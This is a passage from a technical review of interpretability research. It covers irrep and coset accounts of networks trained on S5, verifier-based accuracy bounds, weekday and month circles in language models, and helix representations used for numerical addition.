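Belonging to a single irrep and being constant on cosets are separate properties, and neither implies the other. The trace of the standard irrep belongs to one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. A function that is 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but it contains the trivial irrep and at least one other. The coset account therefore doesn't explain why each neuron contains only one irrep.

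For a single input of a single neuron, the ρ-set description is equivalent to the two earlier observations combined. It adds an account of how a neuron's inputs determine its output weights and how the neurons together compute the answer.

It also suggests why networks learn some irreps more often than others. In 50 networks with different random seeds, Chughtai and colleagues found that the standard irrep was much more common than the sign-standard one, although both have dimension 4. The sign-standard matrices permute the same five vectors but also negate them for odd permutations, so the smallest ρ-set contains the five vectors and their negatives. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it takes 100 neurons for the sign-standard irrep and 25 for the standard one.

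| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues report that ranking the irreps by ρ-set size gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. The match is clearest at the extremes, since networks often learned the standard irrep and never learned the six-dimensional one. They learned the three in between about equally often. Some networks learned the irrep that needs 144 neurons, more than they had, so they must have used an incomplete circuit or a different one. If a shortage of neurons explains the preference for the standard irrep, that preference should weaken in wider networks.

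### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into proofs of a network's accuracy. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives its exact accuracy, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. A good account should make it possible to guarantee a similar accuracy with less computation.

They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound on the accuracy. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong. The verifier

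1. builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly,
2. computes the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer,
3. calculates from the weights how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin,
4. counts the input pairs for which some margin must remain.

For ρ-sets, bi-equivariance makes the second step cheap, because the idealised network has the same margin on every pair and one run is enough.

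The team trained 100 networks on S5. Checking every pair of permutations took 2.20 seconds per network on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The coset verifier gave a lower bound of 0% for every network.

The ρ-set bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest, which gives the average of 50.4%. Many of the failures deviated from the account, either because the vector p varied between neurons that should have shared it or because the circuit lacked neurons for some pairs (u, v). The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks with neither problem. These 55 account for essentially all of the overall average, so the average bound for the other 45 was close to 0%.

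The 91.7% figure calls for some caution because the researchers identified the two problems while investigating networks with poor bounds, though they defined the problems by the structure of the weights, not by the bound. The time saved also leaves out the work of finding the irreps and ρ-sets in each network, so it is not a practical gain. The account fits networks trained on other groups less often. On S4, the permutations of four objects, 48% of networks had one of the two problems, and on A5, the even permutations of five objects, 78% did.

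A bound of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, even though a tight bound is strong evidence for one. Suppose the idealised network favours the correct answer by a margin of 2, and the verifier can only establish that the differences between the idealised and original networks reduce this margin by at most 3. The verifier then guarantees nothing, even if the actual reduction is 0.1. The coset verifier failed in this way because its idealised networks had positive margins, but its upper bound on the reduction was larger.

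Such allowances depend partly on choices by whoever writes the verifier. The coset account specifies which permutations should give a neuron the same value, but not what the values should be, so the verifier has to use worst-case values. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The bound of 0% is stronger evidence that the coset account is incomplete than that it is false.

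### Interventions that also fit the wrong network

Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions on their 128 S5 networks. For example, if neurons work by cancelling left inputs against right inputs, reversing the sign of both should leave the computation intact, while reversing only one should destroy it. The results agreed with these predictions.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so a coset algorithm is impossible.

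| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention affected both tasks in the same direction. The addition networks had trained for fewer steps, which may explain why noise hurt them more.

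In the ρ-set circuit, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value doubles the logits, because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2 and the x/2 terms add up to zero. Doubling the logits lowers the loss of any network that is already almost always right. This explains the drop in loss, which had seemed especially favourable to cosets because the matrix account gave no reason to expect it. The addition networks' loss also fell, from 0.071 to 0.0045.

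These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but they provide little support for it because other algorithms also pass. A more specific test would replace each neuron's inputs with their averages over cosets. A network that uses a coset algorithm should still work after this change. In a network that adds modulo 53, however, the only averages that change anything are over the whole group, and these would erase the inputs.

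Wu and colleagues similarly tested their own account by replacing all the weights with the idealised ones. This always lowered the loss in networks with neither of the two problems.

### Other seeds, groups and architectures

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: two cyclic groups, two dihedral groups (the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides), S5, S6 and A5. They trained both the one-hidden-layer architecture and a transformer on each group, with four random seeds each.

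In every combination, a few irreps explained at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights, averaged over seeds. Removing the ρ(gh) terms for these irreps always raised the loss above 5. Keeping only those terms lowered the loss on S5 in both architectures, but raised it from 0.0000002 to 0.26 in transformers trained on the cyclic group of order 118. The rest of the computation therefore mattered in some networks.

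As with modular addition, the choice of irreps varied between seeds, which is evidence against strong universality. Most of the 50 S5 networks used two irreps, usually sign and standard, but some used more. The networks consistently learned the sign irrep early, but did not learn the others strictly in order of dimension. Transformers used fewer irreps than the one-hidden-layer networks, despite having more parameters.

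Chughtai and colleagues took the results as support for weak universality, with matrix multiplication as the common algorithm. But most of their measurements test whether a network's parts belong to a few irreps, and the parts of ρ-set circuits do too. The evidence for shared features is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shared algorithm. In all 100 S5 networks that Wu and colleagues examined, neurons belonged to single irreps and were constant on cosets, but in 45 of the networks they did not combine into complete ρ-set circuits.

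### Why training selects irreps

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves, for a simplified network and any finite group, that each neuron almost surely ends up with one irrep (plus its complex conjugate, if that is a different irrep). The group Fourier transform turns a neuron's left inputs, right inputs and output weights into three matrices A_ρ, B_ρ and C_ρ for each irrep ρ. While the logits are small, training approximately maximises

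Σ d_ρ tr(C_ρ* B_ρ A_ρ),

where the sum runs over the non-trivial irreps, d_ρ is the dimension of ρ and * is the conjugate transpose. The total size of each of the three functions stays fixed.

Each term multiplies three strengths from the same irrep, so a neuron scores higher by concentrating its strength in one irrep. Suppose a neuron could score 1 this way. If it divided its strength equally between two similar irreps, each of the three factors would shrink to 0.71 in both. Each irrep would then contribute 0.71³, or about 0.35, for a total of 0.71. Such mixtures can be stationary points of training, but they are unstable, and training from a random starting point avoids them with probability one.

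Under the theorem, the surviving matrices also have rank one, and C_ρ is proportional to B_ρA_ρ. Wu and colleagues had observed both properties in trained ReLU networks, and a rank-one matrix gives a neuron input the form uᵀρ(g)p. But the theorem allows any vector u, while a neuron is constant on cosets only if some non-trivial subgroup leaves u fixed. The theorem therefore explains the irreps but not why neurons are constant on cosets.

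The proof assumes neurons that square their input, small logits, and two stages of training, in which the network learns the directions of the weights first and their scale afterwards. The network is also trained on the whole multiplication table, so the theorem does not cover grokking. Full accuracy is proved only for abelian groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the trivial one, though in experiments networks also reached full accuracy on a non-abelian group of 21 elements.

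The theorem doesn't determine which irrep a neuron learns. In experiments on S4, more neurons learned the higher-dimensional irreps, even though lower-dimensional ones can reach a higher value of the sum above. The paper attributes this to the random starting weights. An irrep of dimension d has d² matrix entries, so larger irreps tend to start with more total strength.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied the order in which networks learn irreps when they multiply k group elements at once. They used the framework of *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) for training that starts from very small weights. Neurons stay almost inactive while they align with a part of the task that the network has not yet learned, and then grow abruptly. In this setting, the network learns one irrep at a time, starting with the highest score

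‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C d_ρ)^((k−1)/2),

where x̂[ρ] is the Fourier transform, at ρ, of the vector that encodes the group elements, and C is 1 for real irreps and 2 for others.

If each group element has its own separate input, as in the S5 networks, the numerator is 1 for every irrep, so irreps of smaller dimension score higher. With two inputs, the score is 0.50 for dimension 4 and 0.41 for dimension 6, a ratio of only 1.2, while with five inputs the ratio is 2.25. Marchetti and colleagues argue that this establishes a form of strong universality, and that Chughtai and colleagues could not see a clear order because the effect is small for two inputs.

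The theory's conditions are far from those of the S5 experiments. The theory assumes polynomial activations, squared error, training on all sequences at once and vanishingly small initial weights. It also assumes that neurons keep their irrep once they become active and that no two irreps have the same score. The last assumption fails on S5 with separate inputs. The formula for a width sufficient to solve the task exactly gives 7,140 neurons for S5 with two inputs, while the trained networks had 128.

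The two theories are compatible, even though one predicts a preference for small irreps and the experiments behind the other found a preference for large ones. A network can learn small irreps first and still devote more of its neurons to large ones. But neither theory explains the preference for the standard irrep over the sign-standard one, since both are real and have dimension 4. The best explanation is still that the two irreps need different numbers of neurons.

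## Weekday and month circles in language models

Large language models encounter weekdays and months as ordinary words in the text they learn to predict, and are not trained on a group operation. Since Engels and colleagues reported circular representations of both, researchers have asked where the circles come from, whether models calculate with them, and whether the points between adjacent days represent anything.

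### How the circles turned up

Engels and colleagues found the circles without searching for weekdays. They started from sparse autoencoders, each of which has a large dictionary of feature directions. Because only a few directions are active at a time, covering a circle takes many similar ones, so a group of similar directions can indicate a feature with more than one dimension. The researchers sorted the dictionary for GPT-2, a small early language model, into 1,000 clusters of similar directions. Then they rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results along pairs of principal components.

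In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one cluster, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active.

Chance can't explain the circle of months, because twelve randomly assigned labels land in calendar order around a centre only once in 20 million assignments. Even a search through 4,000 plots would almost never find such a circle by chance. For weekdays, calendar order is weaker evidence, because a random walk also produces it, with a wide gap between Sunday and Monday. But in Meta's eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, close to the 51 degrees of an even circle,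 so these weekdays do form a closed ring.

### A feature that does not split

A plane of activations might just hold two unrelated one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, like the latitude and longitude of a place, or that are never active together, like separate directions for different breeds of dog. Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so they defined two scores:

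- The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, in bits, at whichever rotation makes it smallest. It is zero if the coordinates are independent at that rotation.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow strip across the plane. It is high if one part of the feature is often switched off.

The weekday cluster in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48 in the plane of its circle. Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two scores, averaged over several planes. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When the scores were combined with a different formula, they ranked 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months cluster's rank depends a lot on the formula.

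Neither score measures whether the points form a circle. Suppose the seven days were tight clusters scattered at random over a plane. One coordinate would usually identify the day, and so the other coordinate, giving up to 2.8 bits of mutual information. A narrow strip would typically contain only two of the seven clusters, giving a mixture index of about 0.29. By these scores, the scattered days would look even less reducible than the real ones. The scores are evidence that the days share one two-dimensional feature, but evidence for a circle has to come from the order of the days and the gaps between them.

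### Writing a different day onto the circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, which is no better than guessing.

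They then intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at the position of the day's name:

1. Reduce the activations there to their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear probe that maps these components to the day's point on a circle.
3. Write in the point for a different day, and set everything outside the probe's plane to its average over all prompts.

The averaging in the last step removes any other copies of the original day. In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. When the researchers substituted points from across the plane, including points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

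The probe's fit is not evidence by itself, because if all five components distinguish days, a probe fitted to a scrambled order of the week would still explain five sixths of the variance in the day averages. A better check uses the autoencoder's plane, which Engels and colleagues found without fitting a circle. In layer 8 of Mistral, writing a new day into that plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.0 logits on average, compared with 2.6 for the fitted probe. When they applied both planes from layer 8 to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.3 logits, while the fitted probe gave none.

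These experiments show that the models read the day from the plane of the circle, but not how the models add. The intervention changes the day before the model combines it with the number of days, and it stops working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. A model that turned Monday into the number 1 and added 2 would respond to the intervention the same way as one that rotated Monday by two sevenths of a turn.

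### Why text produces a circle

A circle of months can arise from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* for word embedding models, which give each word a single vector and learn only from these counts.

Let P_i be the frequency of word i and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. The derivation uses a matrix M with entries close to log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)), which are positive for pairs that appear together more often than they would by chance. Training a word embedding model approximately finds the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinates are its entries in these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

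Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. Then M_ij = C(j − i), where the interval wraps around after twelve months and C(d) = C(−d). Applying M to the wave u_j = cos(2πkj/12) gives

(Mu)_i = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12) = cos(2πki/12) · Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

The sine terms cancel because C(d) = C(−d), which leaves the same wave multiplied by λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12). The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k, and the matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Up to a common factor, month i has the coordinates √λ_k cos(2πki/12) and √λ_k sin(2πki/12), which lie on a circle. If months appear together less often as the interval between them grows, as they do in Wikipedia, λ_k is largest for k = 1. The first two principal components then show the twelve months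 in order. The next pair, for k = 2, goes around twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle.

Karkada and colleagues confirmed the prediction with embeddings trained on 3.37 million Wikipedia articles. They left "May" out when computing the principal components, because the word has another common meaning. The months also formed a circle in the language model Gemma 2 2B, where the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

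In the most informative test, Karkada and colleagues removed the evidence that the derivation relies on by replacing every month–month entry with the value for words that appear together only by chance. They kept 1,000 of the 25,000 possible dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, with nearly the same inner products as the original counts. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often with December than with August, and "beach", which appears more often with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

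The theory explains this robustness. If every seasonal word has its own peak time of year, the entry of M for any two of the N seasonal words depends on the interval between their peaks, and the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N. Erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months is a change of fixed size, so it matters less as N grows. The test also shows that the circle does not come only from texts that list the months in order.

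Storan and colleagues derived the month circle as a special case of a theorem about general groups. In embeddings trained on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, the first four principal components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. Any arrangement that keeps neighbouring months close would probably score higher than shuffled labels. Averaging the co-occurrence values over calendar shifts explained 87% of their variation, which is stronger evidence of symmetry. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the first circle, where perfect symmetry would give 30.

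A network doesn't always reproduce such a pattern from its data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own direction and the circle disappeared. Autoencoders trained on real text formed a month circle when they had to compress 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. The circle may therefore be a way to save space by letting related words share directions, whether or not the network has to add months.

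### Llama adds first and converts afterwards

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than around a circle with twelve positions. Asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that researchers expected models to use the circle, because addition on it wraps around automatically.

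They first looked for the place where the model combines the month with the number of months. For each layer, they used optimisation to search for a small subspace of the activations at the end of the prompt that holds, for example, the starting month. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping in a different month or number of months changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after this MLP, the success rate for months dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could now swap the answer itself. The same happened for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums such as "6+8=".

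If the model added by rotating a circle, a circle should appear at the end of the prompt in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues repeated the probing method of Engels and colleagues and found circles at the position of the starting month or day throughout the network. But at the end of the prompt, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs. A failed probe is weak evidence that no circle exists, because the circle could lie outside the five components that the probe uses.

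Patching between calendar questions and plain sums gives much stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At layer 18, these patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

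In the other direction, they copied the activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. Across the month questions, it gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they gave different numbers after patching. Patching often revealed the correct sum even for questions the model got wrong, such as 30 for "twenty months after October."

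These results are incompatible with a calculation on a twelve-month circle. In the cyclic group of order 12, twelve steps of one month lead back to the start, so 3 and 15 are the same point, but in layer 18 those steps lead to a different number.

The model does use circles for the sum, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the total for every period up to 150. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circles with periods 5 and 10, the sums 2 and 14 are far apart, although both mean February:

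| Period of the circle | Angle of 2 | Angle of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (not used for the sum) | 60° | 60° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |

The periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, so the model needs the longer periods to distinguish 4 from 14. Changing these Fourier features also changed the answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", setting the features to their values for 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June, and such changes generally worked. But the researchers had to make the features ten times as large as usual, which suggests that the model also relies on other information.

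They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. They chose neurons whose output weights lie largely in the answer subspace for plain sums. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

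The neurons fall into groups with different periods. For example, one neuron of period 10 responds both to seven months after June and to seven hours after 06:00. Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two inputs. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting point from one input and the number of steps from the other. Together, the neurons of one period produce a vector that points to the sum on that period's circle. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching them off makes the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

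The model's errors also fit this account. It was right on every month question with a sum of 12 or less, on 68% of those just above that range, and on 31% of those with sums above 24. A rotation has no starting point, so a model that used one should handle four months after November as easily as four months after January. But Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 month questions that Engels and colleagues gave it, and more than half of those questions go past December. They used a different prompt and counted only names of months as possible answers, so the errors may reflect the conversion in one setting more than how the models add.

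Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, and they caution that other models may work differently. They also tested only forward steps, not backward ones such as four months before July.

### Seven states or a continuous ring

A circle could still represent time continuously, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B. When they added "very early" or "very late" to the name of a day, its activation moved slightly towards the previous or next day.

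Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues added evidence from interventions in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the model's activations along it. The probabilities the model gave to the days changed smoothly, which suggests that points on the curve between two days have a meaning, such as uncertainty about which day it is.

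Gupta and colleagues tested the same kind of curve in three models and concluded that it connects seven discrete states. In their first test, they moved the activation of a day's name along the curve in layer 2 and recorded the effect near the output. The model's predictions barely changed near each day but changed quickly about halfway to the next.

They also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change in layer 2 affects a late layer. Earlier studies found that normal activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sensitivity map had seven minima, one at each day, which extended outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

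| Direction of the tiny change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The differences are large only along the ring, and GPT-2 XL shows almost none in the other directions. A path between any two unrelated words might also produce a step, so the test would be more convincing if it included a continuous concept for comparison. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour in future work. They also note that researchers don't yet know why regions of low sensitivity exist or how reliably these regions mark normal activations.

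The other tests don't depend on sensitivity. If the ring represented time, each hour would span about two degrees, and late evening would be around 25 degrees from the middle of its day. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the days by at most 6.3 degrees. The shifts went in the expected direction, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation between hours, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

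The researchers then tested whether the small shifts matter, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving it equally far off the ring, in a direction that separates early from late, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents and uses the time of day, but not through the position on the ring.

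Activations also didn't fill the gaps between days when a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". They stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the choice became more even. This was clearest for pairs two or three days apart, since the clusters for neighbouring days overlapped.

In natural text, activations for the same day varied widely and seemed to fill the spaces between days. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced it with each of the other six. The context mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating them. After they subtracted this shift, the spread within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring. Even if all the remaining spread were along the ring, it would be only about 13 degrees, roughly a quarter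 of the distance between adjacent days.

These results weaken the continuous interpretation of the "very early" and "very late" shifts. The shifts are real but small, they are not specific to time, and the model apparently doesn't use them. The results also limit what we can conclude from the smooth steering result. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations at the end of the prompt in layer 28, close to the output, where moving gradually between two answers naturally changes their probabilities gradually. When Gupta and colleagues used the same prompts but moved the activations at the day's name in layer 2, the probabilities again changed in steps.

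Engels and Michaud commented on a draft of the paper by Gupta and colleagues, as did Thomas Fel from the steering study. Neither group appeared to have published a reply by early December 2026.

### What survives in each model

| Claim | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Geometric: the days or months lie in order on a closed ring | Holds for days in Llama-3.1-8B, with good evidence for days or months in several other models |
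| Geometric: the ring is continuous | Fails for days in Llama-3.1-8B, with weaker evidence against it in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL |
| Algebraic: steps combine as in a cyclic group | Holds approximately for the positions of the names, but fails for the sums in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Causal: the model reads the day or month from the ring | Holds in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |
| Causal: the model adds by turning the ring | Fails in Llama-3.1-8B and remains open in the others |
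| Universality: different models share the ring | Likely, because models learn from similar text |
| Universality: different models add in the same way | Untested beyond Llama-3.1-8B |

Llama 3 8B probably adds in the same way as its successor, because the two models are so similar. Mistral 7B is a more interesting case, and copying its activations from "three months after December" into a plain sum would help show how it adds. An answer of 15 would be evidence that it also adds first and converts the sum to a month afterwards, while an answer of 3 would suggest that it has already wrapped around.

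## Helices for numbers in language models

Whole numbers don't repeat as weekdays do, so the shifts made by adding and subtracting them form an infinite group. A circle that repeats after a whole number of steps, such as ten, can't represent this group faithfully, because numbers a full turn apart land on the same point. A helix can, because each step combines a fixed turn around a circle with a fixed advance along a line.

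Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalised helix, which combines several circles with one line. All three models treat each of these numbers as a single token (a unit into which a model splits text). GPT-J solved 80.5% of the sums of two such numbers, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B solved 98%. Most of the detailed tests used GPT-J.

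### Nine functions for a hundred numbers

The formula for the activations h_a at the number a is h_a = C B(a), where C is a matrix of fitted coefficients and B(a) lists nine functions of a:

- a itself, which gives the line;
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, which give the circles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 because the Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for 360 consecutive numbers had peaks at those periods. The peak at 2 vanished when they used 361 numbers; no Fourier frequency has a period of exactly 2 when the count is odd. They kept the period of 2 because it affected the model's answers in later tests. They were wary of long periods, but included 100 because its signal was strong and people write numbers in base 10.

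To fit C, they reduced each layer's activations to 100 principal components and used linear regression. The reduction loses no information. The model reads from left to right, so its activations at the first number can't depend on the second. The 100 numbers therefore give only 100 different vectors, which span at most 99 dimensions around their mean. The helix describes the resulting 10,000 values (100 components for each of 100 numbers) with 900 coefficients, but 100 of those have no effect because they multiply sin(2πa/2), which is zero for every whole number a.

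The helix was compared with three other fits. PCA kept the first nine principal components of the real activations. It is the most flexible of the four because it gives each number its own nine coordinates, whereas a formula fixes each number's coordinates on the helix. The circle fit dropped the helix's linear term and kept its other eight functions. The polynomial fit used the nine powers from a to a⁹.

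### The controls

The main test was to patch fitted values into the model. For example, the researchers could run GPT-J on 31 + 25, replace the activations at 31 with the fitted values for 47, and measure how much the logit of 72 rose. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems. In the best layer, the correct logit rose by 7.21 with the helix fit, 6.13 with PCA, and 8.34 with the real activations. The helix can beat PCA because PCA keeps the directions that vary most, which may not be the ones that matter for addition. The faster waves in the fit were smaller than the slower ones, so nine principal components can easily miss them.

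As a second control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the held-out 20%. The helix and the circles still beat PCA. They also shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, and the resulting helix had no relevant effect on the answers, so the nine functions are not flexible enough to fit an arbitrary set of a hundred points.

Removing the helix directions from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. This is strong evidence that the directions contain something necessary for addition, but weaker evidence that the model represents numbers as a helix, since removing other directions with as much variance might do similar damage.

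The shuffle is a weak null because it destroys every relation between numbers. Suppose a model added one vector for the last digit and another for the tens digit, with both sets of ten vectors in arbitrary positions. Anything that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so the Fourier transform would still have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 (and at 3.33 and 2.5). The vector for 47 would be predictable from those for other numbers that end in 7 and other numbers in the forties. Shuffling the numbers would therefore ruin the fit, even though the model had no circles. A stricter null would apply the same random permutation of last digits to every block of ten numbers. The fit should get worse if the last digits lie on a circle in order, and stay about the same on average if their vectors are unrelated.

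The period of 100 has even less support, because the data cover exactly one turn and nothing repeats. Over this range, the sine of period 100 has a correlation of −0.78 with a itself, so the line and the circle of period 100 together amount to a flexible smooth curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted this circle to the numbers that don't end in 3 and found that 93 landed between 89 and 95, which is evidence of continuity, but any smooth curve would pass this check.

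### Where the helix loses

The helix did less well on some other tasks. The table gives the rise in the correct logit in the best layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Helix | PCA | Polynomial | Circles | Real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 6.83 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 6.52 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 4.85 | 7.86 |
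| a modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 4.34 | 6.70 |

For multiplication by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16 and PCA scored 6.65. The polynomial, which has no circles, did nearly as well as the helix. For division by 5, the two were equal. The last task only requires the model to repeat the number, yet the helix achieved just 68% of the effect of the real activations. The helix therefore keeps most of what GPT-J needs for addition but leaves out part of what identifies a number.

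Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that representing numbers on circles makes addition more robust to noise. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an R² of 0.997, and tried to add numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%. These errors make sense if the short periods determine the last digit reliably and the tens are less certain, though a model with separate digit vectors could also make them.

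Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that the models add with the Clock algorithm. In support, they found that a helix for a + b fits the activations at the end of the prompt well, though less well in Llama-3.1-8B. But they could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines.

### Many heuristics instead of one algorithm

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In this account, each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the problem and slightly raises the logits of certain answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron favours answers between 150 and 180, and others respond because 226 is even. Many such small increases add up to make 158 the top answer.

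About 200 neurons per layer were enough for Llama3-8B to do arithmetic well. Nikankin and colleagues compared the problems that activated each neuron with a list of patterns, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons implemented at least one heuristic. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 points from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.

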